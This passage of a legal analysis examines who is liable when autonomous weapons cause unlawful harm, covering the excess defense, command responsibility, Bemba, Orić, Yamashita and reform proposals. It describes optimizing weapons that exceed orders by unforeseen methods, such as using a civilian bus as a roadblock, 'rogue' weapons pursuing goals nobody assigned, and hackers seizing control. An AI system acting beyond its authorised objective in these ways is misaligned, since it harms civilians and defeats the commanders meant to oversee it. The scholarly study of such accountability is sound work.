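Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2024), upheld convictions for instigating all three fires. It reasoned that the hirer had deliberately given up control of events. A hurried look in the dark and a wrong address made confusion quite likely, so he had to bear that risk. Binding's problem of multiplying liability did not arise because the hirer gave a new instruction before each fire.

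A commander who describes a target carelessly creates the same risk of confusion. But the German rule applies only if the intended and actual targets are legally equivalent, as two garages are. A military lorry and a civilian bus are not equivalent under the law of war, because a force may attack only the lorry. The rule would apply if a commander ordered an attack on one hospital and the troops hit another, but it would not turn an order to destroy lorries into an order to kill bus passengers.

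Heinrich also describes a rival view, whose supporters argue that sending a person who makes a mistake should count the same as sending a mechanical tool that goes astray. On this view, Rosahl would be guilty of trying to have the carpenter killed and, at most, of negligently causing the boy's death. An autonomous weapon actually is a mechanical tool. If the commander's intended target was lawful, there is no attempted crime, and the commander could be liable only for negligence.

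### Who pays when an employee strays

Civil law has its own version of the excess defense. An employer generally pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In an 1834 English case about a road accident, the judge explained that a master is liable for a servant who takes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who is on "a frolic of his own".

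*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) tested the limits of this rule. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs when one of its seamen came back drunk from shore leave. For no known reason, he turned several wheels on the drydock wall, opening valves that let in water. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock.

The government argued that the seaman had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard. Judge Henry Friendly accepted that but still held the government liable. He reasoned that an enterprise should pay for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and seamen who return drunk to their ship are a familiar risk of running ships. The court did not require anyone to have foreseen that a seaman would turn those wheels. He added that the government would not have had to pay if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking,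 because that risk had nothing particular to do with ships.

The frolic exception hardly applies to an optimizing weapon, which has no private purposes to pursue. Friendly's test fits such a weapon well, because unexpected methods are a characteristic risk of giving software an objective and leaving the method open. A state that uses such weapons would therefore have a poor defense in a civil court if it argued that the weapon exceeded its orders, even if the weapon's plan surprised everyone.

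This does not settle the commander's own liability. The employer here is the state, and the commander is another of its employees. US law bars most damages claims that arise from combat in wartime. Criminal law also requires personal fault, whereas an employer may have to pay damages even when it is not at fault.

### What a weapon leaves of the defense

When a weapon destroys a bus, the commander can no longer attribute the destruction to a subordinate's choice. In Hart and Honoré's example, a person who starts a fire is still the cause of the damage if an ordinary breeze spreads it, but not if another man deliberately pours petrol on it. The weapon is more like the breeze. The commander could still point to another person who intervened, if there was one.

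| What happened | Whose free choice intervened? | Commander's remaining arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A lieutenant knowingly destroys the bus | The lieutenant's | Attribution and foresight |
| An optimizing weapon destroys it to block the road | Nobody's | Foresight only |
| An operator secretly rewrites the objective so that the weapon attacks buses | The operator's | Attribution and foresight |
| The enemy takes over the weapon and attacks the bus | The enemy's | Attribution and foresight |

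A commander who loses the attribution argument can still be acquitted, because the prosecution must also prove the mental element. If the commander's defense succeeds, a court can still try a lieutenant who exceeded the order, but it cannot try a weapon.

Subordinates and weapons also differ when a commander withdraws an order. In an English case of 1672, three men rode out to commit a highway robbery, but one left the others and took another road. The law did not treat him as an accomplice to the robbery the others committed later that day. A commander who recalls a company can similarly say that whatever it does afterward is its own doing. A weapon that has lost its radio link can't receive the recall and keeps pursuing the old objective, so its later strikes still result from the commander's original decision.

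The argument that a commander could not have foreseen the excess may be stronger for a weapon than for a soldier. Officers can anticipate revenge, looting or panic from experience and military history. An optimizing weapon evaluates plans that no officer would consider. If the engineers, the testers and the commander all failed to imagine that it would use a bus as a roadblock, it is hard to claim that the commander expected it. As these weapons become more capable, they may find stranger plans, which would make the argument more persuasive.

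The argument could also reward ignorance, because a commander who never reads the test reports will be surprised more often than one who does. Courts in many countries limit this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but a commander who is merely incurious may still escape liability.

A surprising method helps the commander only if the kind of harm is also a surprise. Tadić did not need to know who would die at Jaskići, and the man who guided the attackers to the inn did not need to know what weapon they would use. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that civilians use the road and that the weapon's score ignores them can't rely on the novelty of the method. The commander may expect the weapon to kill civilians without guessing that it will use a bus to block a cutting.

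Suppose testers simulate 1,000 nights on the road, and the weapon hits a civilian vehicle on three of them, each time by a method that nobody had predicted. The commander can't foresee the next method but knows the rate, which is 0.3 percent a night. No court would call that a substantial likelihood for a single mission. But if the commander uses the weapon on 400 nights, the chance of at least one strike on a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 70 percent.

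The outcome may therefore depend on whether a court judges one night's order or the decision to use the weapon for a whole campaign. Criminal courts usually look at the particular act and victim. American tort law is similarly reluctant to infer intent from statistics. A builder who knows that some workers will probably die on a large project does not, for that reason alone, intend their deaths. The commander could probably still argue that he did not foresee the strike, but he could claim only that it was unlikely that night, not that it was unimaginable.

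### Weapons that go rogue

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) distinguishes three ways a weapon may act without specific instructions or contrary to them. The paper covers malicious software, but the distinction also works for weapons that move and shoot.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that only a rogue weapon, which acts on its own initiative toward a goal outside the framework of command, falls outside the command, and that command responsibility can't arise in that case. They consider two other cases to be within the command. In the first, the weapon executes an order differently from how the commander expected because it processes the information differently. They don't regard this as disobedience, since the weapon neither refuses nor disregards the order. In the second, the weapon selects targets that nobody named but that fit the commander's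 instructions about what to attack and when, although the commander's actual control may then be in doubt.

On the valley road, a weapon ordered to attack any military supply vehicle might hit a fuel truck that nobody had mentioned. That attack would be within its orders, so it would not be an excess. Hitting the bus was outside its orders, but the weapon did so to stop the lorries, which was its assigned task. It therefore carried out the order in a different way, and the commander can't say that it disobeyed.

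A rogue weapon might keep attacking vehicles after the convoy has surrendered, because its training rewarded destruction in general. From outside, it can be hard to tell such a weapon from one that is pursuing a badly written objective. Investigators could replay the situation with an objective that doesn't reward attacking. If the weapon still attacks, it has probably learned a goal that nobody assigned.

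The word "rogue" suggests a soldier who abandons his orders for purposes of his own. A commander can disown such a soldier partly because the soldier is to blame. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) gives good reason to distrust the comparison between that soldier and an autonomous weapon. She argues that treating autonomous weapons as combatants exaggerates their capacity for self-determined action, while treating them as ordinary weapons understates it.

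Crootof also considers comparisons with child soldiers and animals used in war, which can act unpredictably and lack the mental element for a war crime. She finds these comparisons inadequate as a basis for regulation, but they help test the excess defense. If an army dog attacks a child instead of the sentry its handler pointed at, people don't excuse the handler because the dog chose freely. They ask whether he knew it might attack a child and whether he should have released it there.

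The same questions apply to a rogue weapon. Its behavior may show that the commander had lost control by the time of the strike, but it doesn't show that the decision to launch was innocent. Buchan and Tsagourias say that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon that they haven't tested, or whose behavior they can't reliably predict in that environment. Their rogue category may therefore rule out responsibility for failing to control the weapon after launch, but a court can still examine what the commander knew when launching it.

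Their argument about direct liability is less persuasive. They write that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing environment, nobody can say that the commander intended a war crime or knew that one would occur. This is often true, but not of a commander whose tests and intelligence have already shown that the weapon will hit the bus.

### Tampering by the enemy

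The attribution argument applies again when an enemy interferes, because a responsible person again comes between the commander and the strike. Crootof notes that hackers could take complete control of an autonomous weapon in real time by switching it to a less autonomous mode. If an enemy hacker does this and steers the weapon into the bus, the hacker has used it to kill the passengers. The commander resembles someone whose rifle is stolen and then used by the thief to commit murder.

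The hacker's choice does not always relieve the commander of liability. In an English civil case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house left the door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewelry. The thief acted freely, but the court still held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Protecting a weapon against tampering similarly serves to keep hackers out. Buchan and Tsagourias include this protection among the precautions that a commander must take reasonable steps to ensure. A commander who neglects it may be negligent, though this does not show that he intended or expected an attack on civilians.

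An enemy can also deceive the weapon's sensors without tampering with its software, for example by hiding a military radio on the bus so that the weapon classifies it as an army vehicle. The enemy then deliberately exploits a situation that the commander created, much as the man with the petrol did, and also endangers civilians unlawfully. But one side's violation does not release the other from its duties toward civilians, so the attacking force must still do what is feasible to check the target. If it knows that the enemy has used this trick before, claiming to have been surprised is a weak excuse.

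Commanders have a reason to blame hackers for a strike that embarrasses them. The wreckage looks the same whether an enemy altered the weapon's objective or the designers failed to account for civilians in it. Investigators would need a protected copy of the software and its records to tell the difference. Without them, a false claim of tampering is difficult to disprove.

### Judging the user by an objective standard

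If lack of foresight is the only ground left for relieving a commander, lawmakers could narrow it by judging commanders on what they should have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose objective standards of this kind for AI in general. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a program that has none.

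They suggest that the law should presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also suggest that where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, it should instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Their general principle is that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

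The principle is attractive here because replacing the lieutenant with a weapon removes a person who could have stood trial. But Ayres and Balkin work through only defamation and copyright, although they name criminal law as a field with the same problem. Their main argument is also weaker for criminal trials. They say the law looks at what a person actually intended or knew mainly to protect human freedom and to avoid deterring innocent conduct. Neither reason applies to a program, which has no freedom to protect and can't be deterred. But the defendant in a criminal court would be the commander, who can go to prison and can be deterred from lawful military decisions.

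Criminal law also generally requires personal fault, which the ICTY judges called the foundation of criminal responsibility. This principle is a strong objection to strict liability, which would convict even a commander who had taken every sensible precaution, but a weaker objection to liability for negligence, because carelessness with a dangerous weapon is a kind of fault. Buchan and Tsagourias read the ICC's Statute as already punishing negligence, because it covers commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes.

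Negligence can't justify treating a careless commander as if he had wanted the deaths. One commander might send the weapon because he wants the passengers dead, while another might send it having forgotten to ask whether its objective covered civilian vehicles. If courts extended a presumption of intent from the program to its user, they would convict both of deliberately attacking civilians. The second commander may deserve punishment for his carelessness, but not for a deliberate attack.

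Ascribing intentions to the weapon carries a different risk. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. If a court described a strike as the weapon's own intentional act, the commander might argue that the weapon, like a lieutenant, was an intervening actor that had made the choice. That would revive the attribution argument, although the weapon could not be put on trial. Ayres and Balkin avoid this by insisting that programs are never the responsible actors, and a court that borrowed their presumption would need to adopt that rule too.

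A separate, lesser offense of unreasonably releasing an autonomous weapon would fit the careless commander's fault better. A December 2023 US Senate bill on AI in finance offers a partial model. It would have made people liable for certain violations of securities law involving AI, whatever their intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. But for a crime that carries a prison sentence, the prosecution should have to prove that the commander failed to take such steps. A commander who had taken them would be acquitted, even though the passengers were dead and nobody else could be convicted.

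## Whether a weapon can count as a subordinate in law

Under command responsibility, a commander who neither ordered nor expected a crime may still be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. This form of liability seems well suited to cases where an optimizing weapon destroys a bus nobody meant it to hit, because the usual complaint is that the commander should have foreseen the danger and not launched the weapon.

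The doctrine applies only if the weapon is a subordinate, or if some human subordinate committed a crime with it. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon can be a subordinate, while Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that it can't. According to Heller, nearly all scholars, whether they criticize or support autonomous weapons, agree that the doctrine doesn't apply between a human commander and a machine.

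### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when his troops massacred civilians and prisoners. A US military commission tried him in Manila in 1945 for failing to control them. Yamashita replied that the American advance had cut his communications and that he had not known of the crimes. The commission sentenced him to death. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, holding that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done their best to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and then charged him with losing it.

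The Court did not define what a commander must have known. In an essay for the Lieber Institute, White credits the Court with the rule that commanders are responsible for crimes they "knew or should have known about", but that wording reflects later law.

In 1977 states put the rule into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 87, commanders must prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their control, and make sure their troops know the law. Article 86 says when a subordinate's breach also makes the superior responsible. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although it supports many of its provisions. The statutes of the ICTY and the ICC later made the rule a basis for convicting individuals.

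| Element | Additional Protocol I | ICTY | ICC, Article 28 (military commanders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Superior and subordinate | Effective control over subordinates | Effective command or authority, and control, over forces |
| Knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude it | Knew or had reason to know | Knew or should have known |
| Failure | Did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress | Did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report |
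| Causal link | Not mentioned | Not required | Crimes must result from a failure to exercise control properly |

Every version also presupposes an underlying crime or breach by someone else.

Courts disagree about what the commander is guilty of. In 2005 ICTY trial judges held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, and not as though he had committed them himself. Article 28 of the ICC's Statute makes commanders responsible "for crimes" that their forces commit. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the ICTY's view, and much of their case depends on it, because a commander can breach a duty to supervise a weapon as well as a person. Spadaro notes that most scholars and judges now take the other view. If the commander shares responsibility for a subordinate's crime, it matters a great deal whether the subordinate is something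 that can commit one.

### Effective control over a person and over a tool

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank alone doesn't prove it, since a colonel whose battalion has mutinied may lack it. A militia leader may have it without holding any official post.

The ICC trial judges who convicted the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 listed ten signs of effective control. They include the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, to promote and discipline, to control money and equipment, and to represent the group in negotiations. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these signs fit autonomous weapons. A commander can instruct a weapon, restrict it to certain targets, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it. Like a soldier, it makes its own decisions within limits set by a larger system of command.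 Buchan and Tsagourias accept that commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones, but they don't think this changes the relationship.

Spadaro answers that commanders decide where and when to use every weapon they have, yet nobody calls a howitzer a subordinate. Spadaro adds that the remaining signs of effective control, such as discipline and promotion, make sense only for people. This second argument is weaker, because the judges offered the list of signs as a guide, and a platoon leader can have effective control without managing finances or negotiating with anyone.

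Spadaro's better argument, about the purpose of command, is that a weapon can't take on legal duties as a subordinate does. When an army delegates authority down the ranks, the person at each level takes on both the authority to use force and the legal duties that come with it, and the superior must then supervise that person. The US Defense Department's law of war manual says the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. So when a commander launches a weapon, the people who planned, approved and launched the attack keep the whole duty to attack only lawful targets. On this view, the commander is more like a gunner who didn't check where the shell would land than a superior who supervised badly.

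Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. This perception may affect how officers behave, but it doesn't give the weapon legal duties.

Even on Buchan and Tsagourias's terms, the doctrine works worst for the most independent weapons. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at the Iranian nuclear site of Natanz. The site's network wasn't connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm couldn't reach it once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias say that in such cases a court would have to examine whether the commander still had effective control. It's hard to see how he could have had much. At the other extreme, an officer who approves each target before the weapon fires is directly responsible for the choice, so command responsibility isn't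 needed to hold him liable.

Treating the weapon as a subordinate would matter most in cases between these extremes. Suppose an officer has a screen that shows each target for twenty seconds and a button that aborts the strike. The bus appears, correctly labeled, while the officer is reading his email. He did not intend the attack or know of it, so he is probably not directly liable at the ICC. But he should have known of it and could have prevented it.

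A programmer might also share control. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a programmer within the chain of command supports the commander's control and rarely replaces it. An outside programmer could count as a second commander, but only in the exceptional case where the programmer determines how the weapon will act and the officer relies on this without question. They do not count manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorize weapons for military use as commanders.

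### A crime without a criminal

Under the ordinary rule, a commander is responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime or was about to commit one, and the crime must include both the outward act and the mental element. If a lieutenant shells a village honestly believing it is an enemy camp, he commits no crime for which his captain could be responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this for weapons. One is to argue that a weapon can have the mental element. It detects circumstances, and if its code predicts that a strike will destroy the target, they consider it aware of the result. This stretches the meaning of "aware". A missile's guidance computer also predicts where the missile will land, and no court would say that the computer intends the missile to land there.

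They prefer instead to treat the outward act as enough. They compare the weapon with a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may escape conviction, but the killing is still wrongful, and a commander who could have stopped it should have done so. A killing in self-defense is different because the law regards the act itself as justified, so the commander has no wrongful act to prevent.

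Spadaro objects that an excuse of this kind is exceptional. It applies when a soldier who can normally form the mental element of a crime was prevented from forming it, or was not to blame, on a particular occasion, whereas a machine can never form it. If the outward act alone were enough for machines, command responsibility would no longer depend on anybody's crime in a whole class of cases. Spadaro therefore still requires that the underlying crime be complete.

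Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that a commander must act before a crime is complete, and that a court can convict him without knowing which soldiers were guilty. Both points are true, but they concern what the commander or the court has to know. They don't show that a commander can be liable when no soldier is guilty. If investigators find ten prisoners with their hands tied and bullet wounds in the back of the head, they can infer that somebody in the unit murdered them, even if they never learn who. They can't draw the same inference from a destroyed bus on a road where an autonomous weapon was operating.

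The ICTY's appeals judges took this position in the case of Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim fighters around Srebrenica. Trial judges had convicted him in 2006 of failing to prevent crimes against Serb prisoners. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not determined whether the only subordinate they identified as culpable was criminally responsible. A court must establish that guilty subordinates existed, though it need not name them.

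Dropping the mental element would also affect cases without machines. If a lieutenant honestly mistook a bus for a lorry and attacked it, his captain could be responsible for a war crime that nobody had committed, provided the captain should have foreseen the mistake. Lawmakers might want that result, since poor training causes many such mistakes. But it would be a new offense of careless supervision, and lawmakers should say so openly.

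### Had reason to know, or should have known

Under the ICTY's test, a commander "had reason to know" of a crime if information available to him would have put him on notice. The information can be general, so reports that a platoon is violent toward prisoners may be enough, even if nobody has predicted a particular killing. But if no such information was available, the commander isn't liable for failing to look for it.

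In the Bemba case in 2009, pre-trial judges at the ICC read the Statute's "should have known" as imposing a more active duty on commanders to inquire into what their troops are doing, whether or not they have received a warning. The trial judges did not have to decide the point, because they found that Bemba actually knew. The Statute is more lenient toward civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

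The table applies the two military tests to soldiers and, on the assumption that a weapon could be a subordinate, to a weapon.

| With soldiers | With a weapon | Had reason to know? | Should have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about a violent platoon lie unread at headquarters | A test report that the weapon attacks buses lies unread at headquarters | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody gave villagers a way to complain | Nobody asked for a test with civilian traffic | Probably not | Probably |
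| Villagers could complain, and none did | Realistic tests revealed no problem | No | No |

The second row matters most for new weapons, because the warning doesn't exist until somebody pays for the test that would produce it.

Weapons can also produce too much information to check in time. Suppose a swarm reports 600 proposed targets in a night, and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take five hours, but the swarm may strike within seconds of each report. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that no one could infer actual knowledge from reports that are unmanageable or arrive too late. They still expect commanders to question a weapon's reports, and they reject lack of technical expertise as an excuse. A commander who ignores an available software update that would help the weapon recognize civilians may also be at fault.

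Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that once AI systems carry out various tasks across a mission, commanders cannot satisfy the "should have known" standard, and they propose judging commanders by whether they acted reasonably. Their proposal may differ less from existing law than they suggest. Buchan and Tsagourias read the existing test as already based on what a reasonable commander in that position would have known, so it excuses a commander who made proper inquiries and was still surprised. Jenks and Roff are more persuasive when they say that the standard needs peers who can apply it. Experienced officers can tell a court whether a captain should have worried about a drunken platoon, but few can yet say whether a captain should have worried about a particular term in a weapon's objective.

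### Mission command as a reason for not knowing

Commanders who use mission-type orders deliberately don't watch every step, so they know less about what their subordinates are doing. In 2020 the Brereton Report found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. In paragraph 28, the inquiry cited mission command and cleared commanders above patrol level of failing to take reasonable steps that would have prevented or uncovered the killings. It considered that the point about mission command applied even more strongly to special forces, which give patrol commanders a great deal of independence.

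White replied in October 2025 that the law requires diligence. White asks whether commanders had set up supervision, reporting and discipline adequate to the risks, and whether they acted on warning signs. Mission command should make these questions easier to answer, because it works only if commanders know their people well enough to decide how much freedom each can handle.

This is right as a description of the doctrine, but White goes beyond the law in writing that if the systems for detecting wrongdoing fail, "the failure belongs to the commander." A reasonable system can fail because people falsify evidence. The inquiry described soldiers planting weapons and radios on the bodies of people they had killed, so that reports and photographs would show lawful kills. Whether a commander should have recognized the deception depends on what else he had heard. White also compares the inquiry's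 reasoning with Yamashita's defense, but Yamashita said that broken communications had left him unable to supervise, which is different from having chosen to trust his subordinates.

Liability also depends on which law applies, because Australia's criminal code replaces the ICC's "should have known" with recklessness. The inquiry's finding of no knowledge or reckless indifference therefore matches the national test, and an Australian court might acquit a commander whom the ICC's wording would cover. White's criticism is strongest under the international standard.

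Australia has since dealt with the commanders outside the criminal courts. In September 2024 the defense minister, Richard Marles, withdrew decorations from several officers who held command during the period. Prosecutors have charged at least one former soldier with murder as a war crime, but no officer appears to have stood trial for failing to stop the killings.

The excuse is much weaker when a weapon carries out the order. The army based its trust in elite soldiers on years of selection, training and shared service. A commander has no comparable reason to trust software that he hasn't seen tested. Mission command relies on the subordinate's judgment, and a weapon has none, so the doctrine can't justify a commander's ignorance of how the weapon chooses its targets.

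### What a distant commander had to do

Article 28 requires a commander to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. Bemba's case shows that liability can depend heavily on how a court interprets "reasonable".

In October 2002 Bemba, who led a rebel movement in northern Congo, sent some 1,500 of his fighters into the neighboring Central African Republic to help its president defeat a coup. Over the next four and a half months they murdered, raped and looted. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo, but he visited the troops, warned them about misconduct, set up inquiries and had seven men tried for minor looting. The ICC's trial judges considered these measures grossly inadequate and in 2016 sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

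The appeals judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country, where he depended on the local authorities to investigate. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and an inquiry's narrow mandate or limited results do not prove that he failed. For that, the inquiry's shortcomings must have been serious, and he must have known of them and been able to correct them. The majority also held that many of the crimes in the verdict were outside the charges. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

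The acquittal means that a court must ask what a commander could realistically have done from where he was, not that distance excuses him. If a weapon's radio link has failed, he may be able to do almost nothing after launch. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest only that a commander who has lost contact with a cyber weapon might warn the enemy that it is uncontrolled in their network.

Before launch, however, a commander has far more control over a weapon than Bemba had over his troops. The commander can restrict the weapon's area, keep it at base, or have engineers change its objective, whereas Bemba could not change what 1,500 men wanted as they crossed the river. If command responsibility applied to weapons, most of the argument would therefore concern the hours and months before launch, a period for which a defendant would gain very little by citing Bemba's remoteness from his troops.

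The Statute's causal link might also be easier to examine for a weapon than for a human subordinate. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly, and the judges in Bemba's case disagreed about what this means. Some would have required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, while others rejected the need for a causal link between the failure and the crimes. If investigators have preserved a weapon's software, they can simulate the night on the valley road with a ban on civilian vehicles added, and see how often the weapon still hits the bus. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is, but courts usually have no comparable evidence.

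### Withdrawing a weapon instead of punishing it

A commander who learns of a crime too late to prevent it must still discipline the offender or report the matter to someone who can. Disciplining or reporting a weapon seems pointless. Spadaro argues from this that a commander never has effective control over a weapon in the legal sense, because effective control consists of the ability to prevent and punish, and a commander can never punish a weapon.

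Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the ICC's Statute uses the verb "repress", which the trial judges in the Bemba case defined with words such as "subdue", "restrain" and "hold back". On that reading, a commander represses a weapon's misconduct by correcting its software or withdrawing it.

Correcting a weapon's software may prevent a repetition better than punishment would, because engineers can install the same correction in every copy of the weapon, whereas a prison sentence for one soldier may or may not deter the others. But a software update doesn't express that somebody did wrong, as punishment does. The commander can still report the strike so that investigators can look for a guilty programmer or operator. Spadaro's point is that if they find nobody, the duty to punish applies to no one.

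Courts have generally refused to hold a new commander liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that limit. The limit matters more for software, because a defect stays in the weapon when its commander leaves. Even with that limit, a new commander who learns of an earlier unlawful strike and launches the same unmodified weapon is failing to prevent the next one.

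### When people commit the crime with the weapon

Command responsibility applies in the ordinary way when a human subordinate uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. A sergeant who launches the weapon knowing that it will hit the bus commits a war crime. If his captain should have known what he was about to do and took no reasonable steps to stop him, the captain is liable at the ICC. The captain doesn't need effective control over the weapon, because he has it over the sergeant.

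Spadaro extends this to the superiors of programmers and developers, but with more conditions. A programmer may have written the faulty code years before the war began, so a prosecutor would have to link that work to both the armed conflict and the eventual crime, and also prove the programmer's mental element.

The first unexpected strike will usually fall outside command responsibility. If the sergeant had no idea that the weapon would hit a bus, neither he nor any other subordinate of the captain committed a crime. After that, both men are on notice. If they send the weapon out again unchanged and the sergeant now has the mental element that the crime requires, the captain may be liable for not stopping him. At the ICC, though, one earlier strike is unlikely to make the sergeant virtually certain of another. The captain could then be careless in the way Article 28 condemns and still escape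 liability, because the sergeant lacked the mental element for the underlying crime.

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create only one new gap in command responsibility, and a very narrow one. The gap arises only when a human has committed a crime with the weapon, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside every chain of command, military or civilian. If the group is within a chain of command, a court can use the approach from Orić's case. For example, prosecutors who know only that the culprit was one of a contractor's programmers could charge the executive who controlled them.

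That executive would be harder to convict than an officer, because the knowledge test for civilians is more lenient. More importantly, the gap is narrow because Heller counts only cases in which a human committed a crime. When nobody did, he relies on his parity argument, since command responsibility also fails for soldiers' honest mistakes. As with direct liability, that argument doesn't cover a weapon that identifies the bus correctly and destroys it. A reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), ties the gap to people's loss of control over the choice of target, which a comparison of error rates can miss.

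### Why the analogies break down

Crootof thinks the trouble starts with trying to fit these weapons into an existing category. The law regulates weapons through their design and combatants through training and punishment, so the choice of analogy can decide in advance whether an army may use one. If an autonomous weapon is a weapon, an army may use it wherever it can do so lawfully, even if the weapon can't tell a soldier from a civilian by itself. If it is a combatant, that inability disqualifies it. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents both switch between the two analogies as it suits them, and Crootof admits having done so too.

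Neither "weapon" nor "combatant" fully covers a system that optimizes an objective. Legal reviews of new weapons have no accepted method for assessing a system that keeps learning after approval. Combatant training is designed for people with common sense and basic morality, and it uses the threat of punishment to deter those who lack them.

Child soldiers resemble autonomous weapons more closely, but recruiting or using them at all is a crime, while using an autonomous weapon is not in itself a crime. A commander of child soldiers is therefore liable from the start.

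Animals may be the best comparison, but there is almost no law about them. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under tanks, using Soviet diesel vehicles for practice. Crootof relates that in battle the dogs sought out the familiar smell of Soviet tanks instead of the German ones, which ran on gasoline. The dogs had learned what their training rewarded, as an optimizing weapon does. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children. Today a court would look at the handler, but Crootof finds no settled rule for the court to apply.

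She shows that no category fits completely, but one may still fit better than another for a particular purpose. For deciding who is criminally liable, the weapon's inability to bear duties or guilt matters most, and in that respect it is like the howitzer.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

Several writers accept that current doctrine doesn't cover weapons and propose changing it. The debate is still active. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) began a new series on the subject in March, and *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability to AI-generated war crimes.

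Spadaro describes Peter Margulies and Neha Jain as proposing new versions of the doctrine that would allow for some forms of machine criminality. Margulies proposes a duty of "dynamic diligence", under which commanders would have to keep reassessing the weapon and adjusting its limits, and would answer for its violations if they didn't. This matches what people object to in a careless commander, but it would convict him of a war crime when no one intended one. Spadaro thinks it would widen a mismatch that critics already see in command responsibility, between a superior's modest fault and the grave crime he is convicted of. Crootof adds that a soldier's commander can at least punish what he failed to prevent, and considers it unjust to convict commanders for acts they can neither predict nor punish.

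As with negligence in general, the objection is weaker against Margulies's version, which depends on a failure the commander could have avoided. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) states that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's attack still requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. That is broadly right for direct liability, but not for military commanders under Article 28. The remaining unfairness is mostly in how the commander's offence is labelled and sentenced. Crootof mentions Jens David Ohlin's proposal for graduated liability, which could reduce this unfairness by distinguishing degrees of fault.

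James Kraska prefers the broader idea of command accountability, which, as Spadaro explains, includes administrative and other non-judicial measures alongside criminal responsibility. This fits how armies already work, as when Australia withdrew decorations. But an officer may lose a career over a strike that no one could have foreseen, and victims' families may see a reckless officer receive only a reprimand. Command accountability also leaves the decision on such measures to the institution that chose the weapon.

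Jenks and Roff's "acquisition accountability" would shift criminal liability from the commander to the officials who bought or approved the weapon, if the violations were objectively foreseeable. This is fair where those officials hid or ignored a defect, but less fair where an official approved the weapon for open desert and a commander used it on a road used by civilian buses.

Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, leaves the criminal rule as it is and uses it to decide how much control humans must keep. Miller argues that armies should accept only weapons that commanders can understand, limit in time and space, and investigate after something unexpected happens. Spadaro also wants the law to focus on keeping a human in sufficient control, so that this person is directly responsible and a superior can be responsible in turn. These proposals are fair to a commander who really has that control.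 But an army could assign an operator to watch the weapon, give him no realistic chance to stop it, and blame him afterward. Spadaro acknowledges that convicting such an operator would come close to punishment without fault.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Main cost in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend command responsibility to machine conduct (Margulies, Jain) | The commander, for a war crime | A careless officer carries the label of a much graver crime |
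| Command accountability (Kraska) | The commander, often outside the courts | Blameless officers may lose careers, and guilty ones may escape trial |
| Acquisition accountability (Jenks and Roff) | Officials who approved the weapon | They may answer for uses they did not foresee or choose |
| Keep a human in control (Spadaro, Miller) | The operator and that person's superior | An operator may take the blame without real control |
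| Strict state liability (Crootof) | The state | The public pays, and a careless individual may not |

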